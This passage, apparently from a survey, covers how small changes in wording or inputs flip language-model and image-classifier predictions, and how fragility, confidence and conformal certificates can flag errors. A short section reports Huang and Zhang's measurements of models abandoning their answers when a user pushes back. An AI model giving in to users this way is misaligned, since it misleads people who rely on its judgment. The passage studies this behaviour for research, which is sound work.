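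*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compares the accuracy gap between the best and worst wordings for the whole set of questions with the average gap for single questions. For the whole set, the gap is 75% − 50% = 25 points. For single questions, the average gap is 50 points, because questions 2 and 3 each range from wrong to right and the other two do not vary. The share of the variation that no fixed ranking of wordings can explain is 1 − 25/50, or 50%. This share averaged 54% in Sadrieh's tests of four models, so finding the best overall wording removes only part of the problem.

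Sadrieh cites earlier studies in which accuracy varied by up to 76 points between equivalent formats of a prompt, and in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older Meta model, differed by 45 points.

A few random changes seldom reveal the worst case. The smallest change that turns applicant B's approval into a refusal has size 0.092. Only about 4% of random changes of size 0.1 to B's three inputs lead to a refusal, because the change has to point in nearly the right direction. An analyst who tries six such changes has a 78% chance of seeing no refusal.

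The problem grows with the number of inputs. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derive a limit on how much a small change can affect a language model's output:

change in log probability ≤ length of the gradient × size of the change

The sizes refer to the numbers the model uses to represent the text internally. The limit is approximate because it assumes the model is linear near the original prompt. A change reaches the limit only if it points exactly along the gradient. With d inputs, a change in a random direction typically reaches about 1/√d of the limit. For the photographs in the SensX tests, each made up of 150,528 numbers, this is about 1/388. This helps explain why the distortions that Szegedy and colleagues searched for did more damage than heavy random noise.

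An analyst who has the gradient can follow it to search for the worst case. Words can't be changed gradually, so for text the analyst can try many candidate changes, keep the most damaging one and build on it. Either method finds only the worst case among the changes tried, so the result depends on how many the analyst tried. If each change flips 5% of decisions independently, 12 changes will flip 46% at least once, and 100 changes will flip more than 99%. A worst-case figure should therefore come with the full list of changes tried.

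### Rerunning the unchanged input

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" with probability p. Two runs on the identical question then disagree with probability

2p(1 − p).

If a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them with probability 0.9, two independent runs of the same question will disagree 18% of the time. An analyst who reworded such questions and found a flip rate of 18% would therefore have no evidence that the wording mattered.

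Because answers can vary between runs even when the input stays the same, the analyst also reruns the unchanged input as a control and subtracts its flip rate. If rewording a question lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.7, the answers to the original and reworded questions disagree 34% of the time, 16 points more than in the control. The subtraction can miss a shift when the original decision is close. If rewording raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the flip rate is 50% both with and without the change. Comparing how often each answer appears over many runs reveals the shift.

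Control runs matter even more when measuring the worst case. A model with a 95% chance of being right on each run has a 46% chance of being wrong at least once in 12 runs of the same wording.

This background rate varies between models. As a control, Huang and Zhang repeat the whole conversation without the line of disagreement, then subtract the control's flip rate from the main result. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, changed its answer in up to 26% of the controls in some arithmetic tests. Without the subtraction, those flips would have counted as giving in to the user.

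The number of reruns a test needs depends on its purpose. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific tasks, averages three runs of every original and altered task. That may be enough for an average over many tasks, but it gives little information about any single task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses 50 runs per question to estimate how often language models that grade answers give different judgments when rerun on the same question.

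To test whether a particular attribute matters, an analyst needs a second control, a harmless change of about the same size. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, while paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions out of 919, well within the margin of error. The gender swap alone would have looked like evidence of bias, but the model was about as sensitive to an ordinary rewording.

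Yang and colleagues applied the same check to an earlier study of treatment advice that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, roughly what chance would produce at an uncorrected 5% threshold. The method can still detect effects, such as a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Two changes can flip answers at similar rates even if one pushes answers both ways and the other pushes them all the same way, so Yang and colleagues test direction separately.

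### Splitting the variance

Brittlebench, which Meta first posted in March 2026 and revised in October, separates brittleness from the difficulty of the questions. Romanou and colleagues score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and divide the variance of these scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

The first part is large when some questions are easy and others are hard. The second is large when the model answers the same question correctly with some wordings and incorrectly with others. Brittleness is the second part divided by the total.

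In the four-question example, 11 of the 20 answers are right. The average score is 0.55, and the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. A question that is right a share p of the time has a variance of p(1 − p):

- Question 1: 1 × 0 = 0
- Question 2: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- Question 3: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- Question 4: 0 × 1 = 0

The average within questions is 0.40/4 = 0.10, which leaves 0.1475 between questions. Brittleness is 0.10/0.2475, or 40%.

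Question 4 adds nothing to the variance within questions because the model always gets it wrong, but it adds to the total variance, which makes the model look less brittle. Without it, brittleness would be 68%. Sadrieh addresses this by reporting the variance within questions only for questions the model answered correctly at least once. In the example, this raises that variance from 0.10 to 0.133.

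The percentage can also rise when a model improves. If the model learned to answer question 4 correctly in every wording, accuracy would rise to 80% and the total variance would fall to 0.16. The variance within questions would still be 0.10, so brittleness would rise from 40% to 62.5% even though no additional answers flipped. Readers therefore need the variance within questions as well as the percentage.

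Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once and assumed that the models' randomness was negligible. Any remaining randomness adds to the variance within questions, so they describe that variance as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

### What Brittlebench found

The study covers eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six are multiple-choice, and the other two ask for computer code and solutions to arithmetic problems. The models are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, whose parameters anyone can download. The table gives results for six of the eight models. Each drop, in percentage points, is the largest caused by any single change in its group, averaged over the multiple-choice benchmarks.

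| Model | Original accuracy | Changes to words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

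Romanou and colleagues report that average performance fell by at most about 21%. This matches the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1-8B lost, half its score, when the question had five quotation marks at each end.

Changes to words affected every model, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, by a similar amount. The table shows the most damaging change in each group, so it overstates the typical effect. The six kinds of change to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 3.2 points, about half the figure in the table. The results also vary between benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's 9.3-point loss runs from 4.1 to 17.2.

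Paraphrases did little harm to most models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make a question easier by rewriting it in more standard phrasing.

In most of the open-weight models, about half of the variance lay within questions. In the commercial models it was more than a quarter.

A single change to the input altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. These reorderings were often small, since one swap between neighbours counts as a change and still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.88 to 0.91. Line breaks and quotation marks reordered the models much more, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.67. Each condition was run only once, so it is impossible to tell how many of the smaller reorderings would have happened without any change to the input.

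The results were more erratic outside multiple choice. Padding cut Qwen3-32B's score on the arithmetic problems from 65% to 20%, while added context raised Llama 3.3-70B's score from 54% to 66%.

Two changes together usually lowered accuracy more than one did. In a test of Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, some pairs lowered it by up to about 45%. The order of the two changes also affected the results. Testing only single changes can therefore miss large failures, just as changing one input at a time missed applicant A's refusal.

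Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to altered questions. The alterations lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). Reasoning made even less difference to the relative increase in wrong answers, which was about a third in both cases.

### Measurements on newer models

Researchers have tested the successors to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with fewer kinds of input change. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks. When one word in ten contained a single mistyped letter, average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With the model's reasoning mode on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

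This suggests that reasoning can make brittleness worse, whereas in Brittlebench it helped a little. GPT-5.4's results come from 100 questions per benchmark, so an accuracy near 80% has a margin of about 4 points. The losses are well established, but the difference between the two modes is less certain. Some of the loss may not be brittleness, because a typo in a number can change the correct answer, and damaged numbers dominated the smaller models' failures on arithmetic problems. Brittlebench avoids this by keeping typos out of equations.

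Huang and Zhang tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the models' ranking depended heavily on the kind of change. When the user stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often than in the control run. When the user questioned the answer without giving an opinion, the increase was only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across ten of the models, rankings from the two kinds of disagreement had an average correlation of −0.01. Claude Opus 5 did not move when the user stated the opposite opinion, even on stories where its own answers were divided.

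*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whom or what models protect first in an emergency, compared 262 questions with paraphrases of them and found no reliable shift in the overall choices of four models. Individual decisions could still have flipped in both directions without changing the overall rates.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. A program that looks for the letter "B" may mark a model wrong for writing out option B in full. Rewording a prompt can therefore lower a model's score by changing the form of its answer, even when the answer is the same.

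One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of the instructions for each. On one set of science questions, a standard automatic scoring method put the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 between 25% and 90%, depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each response matched the correct answer, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between wordings for four open-weight models from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a carefully written program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as consistent as the judge's, so flexible scoring does not require a language model.

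This is strong evidence that poor scoring can make a model look extremely brittle, but the same study also contains evidence that some brittleness is real. Human graders checked 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 wordings. They found the model consistently right or consistently wrong on only 73% of them, and on only 52% of a set of graduate-level science questions. Its answers to the rest changed between right and wrong depending on the wording. Average accuracy can stay steady while this happens, as it did between wordings 1 and 3 in the example.

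A more recent check on automatic scoring supports the warning. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested whether a model's refusals depend on the other requests its server handles at the same time. Automatic scoring flagged 63 changes, but manual review confirmed only 17.

Brittlebench's largest score drops may partly reflect failures to follow the answer format rather than changed decisions. Its software reads the answer from a marker that the model has to place around its chosen letter. When the prompt contained worked examples and the question was in quotation marks, Llama 3.1-8B scored 10.7%. Guessing among four or five options would score 20–25%, so many responses probably contained no readable answer, which would still be a problem for users.

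Scoring does not explain the whole drop in accuracy. In their analysis of step-by-step reasoning, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions whose answers the software could not read, and accuracy still fell by 2.4 to 2.8 points. Zhu and colleagues tested four smaller models. Under the same scoring, inserting fillers such as "um" barely changed Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on arithmetic problems, which went from 84.5% to 84.0%. Mistyped letters lowered it to 70.6%, and swapped letters to 56.9%.

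They also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and a typo can break a familiar word into unusual ones. On 100 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1-8B scored 80% with clean text and 42% with typos. Replacing the model's internal representations of the damaged tokens with those of similar clean tokens raised the 42% to 52%, with the scoring unchanged. So at least part of the loss arises when the model reads the question.

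Another difference is that Hua and colleagues mainly varied the instructions and the answer format, while the larger losses in the newer studies came from damage to the words of the question. The answer format can also matter. When Huang and Zhang compared free replies, yes-or-no answers and lettered options, model rankings agreed well across formats for stated opinions (correlations of 0.78 to 0.93) but much less for neutral challenges (0.30 to 0.63). An analyst can guard against scoring errors by reading a sample of flips and counting unreadable answers separately.

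### A diagnosis that changed with the wording

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) includes a medical question that shows the difference between a formatting failure and a changed decision. In the question, a 72-year-old man with a long history of smoking has a cough with increased sputum, shortness of breath, wheezing and a barrel-shaped chest. The model has to choose one of four diagnoses and return it in a fixed format, under the label "answer".

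With the original wording, the model chose the correct diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and followed the format. When the vocabulary changed, it gave the same diagnosis under the label "My answer is", which a strict program would count as a failure. When the sentence structure changed, it chose pulmonary edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs that needs different treatment.

Alkaeed also measured how similar the responses were to a reference text. One standard score was 0.97 for the original wording, 0.75 after the vocabulary changed and 0.67 after the structure changed. The last two scores are close, but only one of those responses contained a wrong diagnosis. A clinic that monitored only text similarity could easily miss the dangerous change.

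The example gives only one response to each wording, so it cannot show whether the original wording would sometimes lead to the wrong diagnosis too. A hospital would need repeated runs to find out. It would also need a clinician to check the altered questions, because one of Alkaeed's synonym examples replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

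Earlier studies that Alkaeed reviews suggest the kind of change also matters in medicine. GPT-4 performed as usual on clinical questions with a few wrong letters, but its performance fell by about 2.8% when the answer options were reordered. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered the performance of two smaller models by 20% and 38%.

### Changes behind an unchanged answer

A model can give the same answer for apparently different reasons. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* extends the four-run test for pairs of inputs to larger groups of words. The researchers hide different combinations of words, run the model on each version, and calculate how much each group contributes beyond its smaller parts. These contributions add up to the model's score for the correct answer.

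In one example, the model has to say which of four animals does not lay eggs, and the researchers change only the heading "Answers" to "ANSWERS". The contribution of the pair "lay" and "eggs" barely changes, from 0.62 to 0.61. The contribution of the group "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" falls from 0.52 to −0.06, although this group contains the words that identify the right answer. The model's answer also changes from right to wrong.

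Many contributions also shifted when the answer stayed the same. In the examples the study shows, 60–80% of the important contributions reversed their sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. A flip rate would count these cases as perfectly stable. The researchers measured this internal sensitivity in 50 open-weight models. It tended to be lower in larger models and when the prompt included worked examples.

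It is less clear how much this hidden instability matters. Large contributions can change and cancel out, and the model's extrapolation to sentences with masked words may distort these contributions. The contributions add up to the score by construction, so this match does not prove that the model uses these groups of words to reach its decision.

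## Using fragility to judge whether one prediction is correct

Flip rates describe a model across many cases, but people who use its output often have to judge one prediction at a time. Suppose a hospital's model has labelled 10,000 scans and the doctors have time to recheck 500. If wrong predictions flip more easily than right ones, the hospital could run the model on slightly altered copies of each scan and send the 500 least stable predictions to the doctors.

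The doctors can already order their work by the model's confidence, without extra computation. Fragility is therefore useful only if it finds errors that confidence misses. The imaginary lender shows how both measures can give the same ranking. A change of size 0.092 overturns applicant B's approval, while applicant A's approval survives any change smaller than 0.5. But B's score of 0.18 and A's score of 0.5 already show that B is closer to the cut-off.

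### Sensitive images and wrong answers

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured local sensitivity at individual test images. Their measure combines the rates at which each class probability changes with each pixel, and it needs no labels. They plotted it against log loss for 1,000 test images at a time, with each plot showing five networks that classified all or nearly all of their training images correctly.

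The images with the highest sensitivity were mostly misclassified. But some misclassified images had a sensitivity many orders of magnitude lower than correctly classified ones, so low sensitivity did not prove that a prediction was correct.

Their algebra explains both results. If p is the probability the network gives the correct class, and the logits respond about equally strongly to pixel changes on every image, the sensitivity of p is roughly proportional to

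p(1 − p).

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. A network therefore looks equally stable whether it is almost certain of the right answer or of a wrong one.

It is also unclear whether sensitivity is a signal separate from the probability itself, because p(1 − p) depends only on that probability. The softmax formula makes a probability near one half move easily, even if the network does not react unusually strongly to that image. Novak and colleagues note that the sensitivity of the raw logits, which leaves out this effect, predicted test performance less well. They called their measure promising for estimating confidence and left that use to future research.

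### Six mild changes against plain confidence

In October 2026, Kalita and Singh compared stability under their six mild image changes directly with confidence. They combined stability, S, and the average change in the top confidence, D, into a consistency score:

C = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × (1 − D)

A photograph that keeps its class in five of six copies, with an average confidence change of 0.10, scores 0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.867.

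They compared the signals using AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They tested 67 combinations of model and data set three times each, for a total of 201 evaluations. Many of the networks were "frozen", meaning that the researchers trained only the last layer on the new task and left the other layers as they were after training on general photographs.

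| Models | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen varied networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Every figure is well above 0.5, so fragile predictions were more likely to be wrong. But confidence ranked the errors better than the consistency score did in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, the difference was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and confidence did better on all 16 combinations of network and data set. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. Running the network seven times per image, once on the original and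 once on each of six altered copies, accounts for a sevenfold increase, and preparing the altered images probably accounts for much of the rest.

Stability alone is a coarse measure because six input changes allow only seven possible values, and it cannot rank the many predictions that stay the same under all six. Coarseness is not the whole explanation, because the consistency score includes gradual changes in confidence and still trails. Kalita and Singh tried other ways of measuring the confidence change, and the best raised the score's AUROC on frozen convolutional networks from 0.819 to 0.833. On the fully trained networks, strengthening the input changes cut the AUROC from 0.903 at the mildest of five levels to 0.755 at the strongest.

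A stability check would be most useful if it caught errors the network makes with high confidence. Kalita and Singh looked only at predictions with a confidence of at least 90%, about 600 images per run, of which 15 were wrong. Stability separated the wrong predictions from the correct ones no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.692 for the consistency score and 0.773 for the margin. When they fitted a model that predicted errors from confidence and margin together, adding stability improved its AUROC by 0.001.

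### When a flip is possible

Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that helps explain these results. Suppose a network gives an image the logits (4.1, 2.9, 0.3). The first class leads the second by 1.2, so the second logit has to gain at least 1.2 on the first to overtake it. The third logit would have to gain at least 3.8.

If a perturbation changes the winner's logit by a and a rival's by b, a flip therefore requires

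margin ≤ b − a ≤ |a| + |b|.

For any two numbers, (|a| + |b|)² is at most 2(a² + b²), because the difference between the two sides is (|a| − |b|)², which is never negative. The sum a² + b² is in turn at most the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. Taking the square root of that sum as the size of the logit change gives the result:

a flip requires margin ≤ √2 × size of the logit change.

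A logit change of (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has a size of √(0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.65. Multiplying by √2 gives 0.92, which is less than the original gap of 1.2 between the top two logits, so this change cannot change the predicted class. The new logits are (3.6, 3.3, 0.4), and the first is still the highest.

A change of (−0.9, 0.6, 0) has a size of 1.08, and √2 times that is 1.53, so a flip is now possible. The new logits are (3.2, 3.5, 0.3), so the prediction does flip. But a large enough change does not always cause a flip. The opposite change, (0.9, −0.6, 0), has the same size but gives (5.0, 2.3, 0.3), which increases the first class's lead.

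Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, proves a related result, that an input change smaller than the margin divided by the local sensitivity cannot flip the class. Sensitivity means the fastest rate at which the gap between the winning logit and any other logit can change near the image. With a margin of 1.2 and a rate of at most 3 per unit, changes smaller than 0.4 cannot flip the class. The estimate of applicant B's distance to a refusal used the same division, with the gradient as the rate. For a trained network, the fastest rate is usually hard to establish.

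### When stability adds no information

Whether a perturbation flips the prediction for an image depends on the prediction's margin and on how its logits move. The original logits already give the margin, so stability can add information only through that movement. Kalita and Singh give an exact condition under which it adds none. If the logits of correct and incorrect predictions start out the same and move in the same way under the perturbations, no score that combines the original logits with stability and confidence changes can have a higher AUROC than the best score that uses the original logits alone.

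Suppose the network is right on 80% of many images with identical logits. If JPEG compression flips 20% of the right predictions and 20% of the wrong ones, the network's original answer is still right for 80% of the flipped images, so the stability test doesn't help judge whether a prediction is correct. Now suppose compression flips 10% of the right predictions and 30% of the wrong ones. It then flips predictions on 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 14% of the images. The test would now be useful, because the original answer is right for only 0.08/0.14 = 57% of the flipped images and for 84% of the others.

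Even if the condition holds exactly, flips can be associated with errors across images with different margins, because images with small margins flip more often and are also wrong more often. An analyst who reports only that unstable predictions have a higher error rate may have rediscovered that low-margin predictions are more often wrong.

Kalita and Singh tested the condition by sorting each run's images into ten groups, so that the images in each group had similar margins. Within these groups, the size of the logit change predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, and it did better than guessing in only 37 of 84 runs. Stability predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.535. At a given margin, the six changes moved right and wrong predictions by nearly the same amount.

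This is strong evidence against using these six changes to find errors in ordinary images. Other kinds of change might still find them. The test also held only the margin fixed, while the proof holds all the logits fixed.

### Averaging the altered copies

Repeated runs can still help if the analyst averages their predicted probabilities. Kalita and Singh did this for the fully trained networks, averaging over mirror images and copies shifted by two pixels. The averaged confidence had an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for the confidence from a single run. This result contradicted their prediction, made before part of the study, that no score of this general type would beat confidence on unaltered images.

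Averaging a network's probabilities keeps information that is lost by only counting how often its answer flips. Suppose a network gives "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.94 on three versions of one photograph, and 0.90, 0.52 and 0.55 on three versions of another. Neither prediction flips, but the averages are 0.93 and 0.66. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging improves the estimate of how likely the original answer is to be right, whereas agreement between versions is a noisier measure of the confidence the network has already reported.

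The improvement is not certain. On the thirteen varied networks, averaged confidence scored 0.865, the same as ordinary confidence. Counting how often the same copies agreed scored 0.742.

Using altered copies during training can also make a network's confidence match its accuracy more closely, which avoids extra runs later. Khazem penalized a network for small margins and for changing its predictions when images were noisy or blurred. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 24.6 to 3.1 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.2%. Rescaling the logits of a network trained without these penalties reduced its gap to 3.4 points, so a user who only needs more realistic confidence figures can get them with far less computation.

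### Noisy images

The redundancy condition should fail when something in the image distorts the network's confidence. Suppose random specks make a network classify a ship as a frog with high confidence. Blurring removes some of the specks and may change the answer. On another speckled image, the network may give the same logits because it has recognized a real frog. Blurring is less likely to change this correct answer than the wrong one.

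Kalita and Singh found this pattern on a standard collection of photographs with 19 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. The consistency score was slightly worse than confidence over the whole collection (0.828 against 0.835), but it scored 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin on the four kinds of random noise. Blurring the image was the most useful single test on these noisy images, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. On images that were already blurred, the consistency score was about 0.04 below the margin.

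Adding consistency features to confidence helped more when the networks were more overconfident. On the noisy images, their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. Across the 19 kinds of damage, overconfidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the gain from adding the features.

A user who doesn't know what damage to expect has difficulty exploiting this. Kalita and Singh fitted a model that combined both kinds of signal, and changed which labelled images it could learn from:

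| Labelled images used to fit the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other kinds of damage, including other noise | 0.067 |
| Other kinds of damage, without any noise | 0.002 |
| Undamaged images only | 0.009 |

The gain nearly disappeared when the training examples contained no noise. When the researchers held out all blurred images and tested on those, adding the consistency features reduced the AUROC by 0.046. A factory whose camera is known to produce grainy pictures could therefore benefit from the test by collecting labelled examples of them, but a hospital that fears some unknown change in its scans could not count on it. Stability can also help to detect inputs that someone has manipulated to mislead a model, although a person who knows about the check can design inputs to evade it.

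### A certificate against flips

Sometimes the user wants to know whether a prediction would survive a small change, whatever its chance of being correct. Kalita and Singh show how to answer this for new images without altering them. Their method uses conformal prediction, a family of techniques that draw guarantees for a new case from its likely rank among earlier ones. With 99 calibration images and a 5% risk level, it works as follows:

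1. Collect 99 images from the same source as the images the model will classify. They need no labels.
2. Run the model on each image and its six altered copies. Take the largest of the six logit changes and multiply its size by √2.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 95th smallest as the threshold. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.95, rounded up if necessary.
4. Run the model once on each new image, and certify the prediction if its margin exceeds the threshold.

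If the threshold is 2.4, the image with logits (4.1, 2.9, 0.3) gets no certificate, because its margin is 1.2. An image with logits (5.0, 1.5, 0.2) has a margin of 3.5 and gets one.

The guarantee follows from the flip inequality, under which a certified prediction can flip only if √2 times the new image's largest logit change exceeds the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration value only if it ranks from 96th to 100th, which has a probability of 5%.

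The 5% is the chance, across all images, that an image both gets a certificate and flips. The share of certified images that flip can be higher. If the method certified only 10% of images, the guarantee alone would allow half of those to flip. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky draw of 99 images can produce a threshold that is too low.

The method was far more cautious than its guarantee requires. At the 5% level, it certified 23% of images on average, and only 0.02% of all images were certified and then flipped, rising to 0.3% in the worst of 84 runs. This caution limits its use. The method certified 63.5% of images for transformers on one set of photographs, but only 1.2% for frozen convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

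The certificate covers only the six changes used in calibration, and the guarantee no longer holds if new images come from a different source. A certified prediction can also be wrong. Certified predictions were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the others. But the certificate is just a cut-off on the margin, and predictions with large margins tend to be right. If a network mistook a rare disease for a common one with a large enough margin, the wrong prediction would still be certified.

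### Language models: asking again, rewording, or asking how sure

Extra runs should be easier to justify for language models. Even when a service provides probabilities, a model can word the same answer in many ways, which splits the answer's probability among them. Researchers therefore often ask the model to state its confidence instead, ask the same question repeatedly and see how often the answers agree, or reword the question and check whether the answer changes.

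*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) measures a model's confidence by asking about the same fact in five wordings. If four of the five answers match, the score is 0.8. An alternative score in the study averages the probabilities the model gives the chosen answer in each wording, much like averaging predictions over altered copies of an image.

Agreement of either kind can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. In the example of four questions in five wordings, the model got question 4 wrong every time. If it gave the same wrong answer in all five wordings, paraphrase agreement would be 1.0, the highest possible score. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" for the equivalent case in which every repeated sample gives the same wrong answer.

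Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared all three signals on 16 models and six sets of tasks. They also tried a fourth, which measures how far the distribution of answers shifts when a harmless sentence is added before the unchanged question. For instance, they put a sentence about tourists visiting an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They compared 30 answers with such sentences to 30 without. The table shows the AUROC for each signal, averaged over the models.

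| Task | Stated confidence | Paraphrase agreement | Repeated samples | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday reasoning | 0.542 | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.532 | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| School statistics | 0.496 | 0.547 | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| Short factual answers | 0.490 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Long factual answers | 0.496 | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Computer code | 0.528 | 0.778 | 0.812 | 0.847 |

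On all six tasks, paraphrasing the question did slightly worse than asking the same question again. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model usually writes the paraphrases and may change the question's meaning. A different answer can then be correct for the reworded question. Adding a sentence leaves the original wording intact, which may be why it worked better.

The added sentences could also distract a model, so Wu and colleagues checked whether they changed accuracy on the statistics questions. The differences in accuracy centred on zero for all 26 models in this check. Their score has a conceptual weakness because it compares two distributions. A model that guesses in the same haphazard way with and without the sentence should show no shift. But two samples of 30 scattered answers seldom match exactly, so the score probably penalizes some of this guessing.

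The averages also don't show differences between models. On the statistics questions, the added sentence was the best signal for GPT-4.1 (0.753), but for Llama 3.1-70B it was worse than repeated samples (0.549 against 0.598).

### Conflicting results on stated confidence

Stated confidence was close to useless in that comparison, but in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found it to be the best signal. They asked two models the same 100 trivia questions. After they corrected errors in the answer key, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples.

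These figures are uncertain because the two models made only nine and eight errors. The test also limited how well agreement could perform, since three samples can separate the questions into only a few levels. But agreement also showed a real weakness, because all three samples supported the wrong answer in four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second model's eight.

In models trained to reason step by step, a single stated confidence also identified correct answers better than agreement between two samples. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.788 on one set of mathematics questions, compared with 0.659 for agreement. On easier arithmetic problems, the figures were 0.687 and 0.633. Averaging the stated confidence over several samples improved the results further, and outside mathematics most of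 the improvement came from the first five samples.

How a model expresses its confidence probably explains part of the conflict. If it gives every answer a confidence near 100%, as Wu and colleagues report models often do even when wrong, those scores cannot be used to rank its answers. Differences in the models, questions and prompts may also matter. Model size is unlikely to be the only reason, because stated confidence was no better than guessing even for GPT-4.1 on the statistics questions (0.499).

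Stated confidence also depends on wording. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, which changed the reported values by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If a service accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the new wording would have reversed 4% to 9% of its decisions. An analyst should therefore fix the wording of the request before choosing a cut-off.

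### More samples do not solve the problem

The largest test of repeated sampling covers older models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, with 50 samples per question in each run. Agreement among samples was always positively related to correctness, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

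GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but its consistency was among the least informative about whether its answers were correct. It gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the science cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent and about as accurate. In a smaller comparison on 50 science questions, Ding found that neither agreement nor stated confidence was clearly better at indicating a correct answer.

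*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found a similar weakness when it tested ways of detecting false statements by a newer model, GPT-5.4. A standard measure of how much the samples differ in meaning had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.63 on six data sets. A score based on token statistics did better on five of them and ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 across all six. Raising the number of samples from 3 to 20 did not reliably improve either approach. If a model strongly favors a false answer, further samples mostly repeat it.

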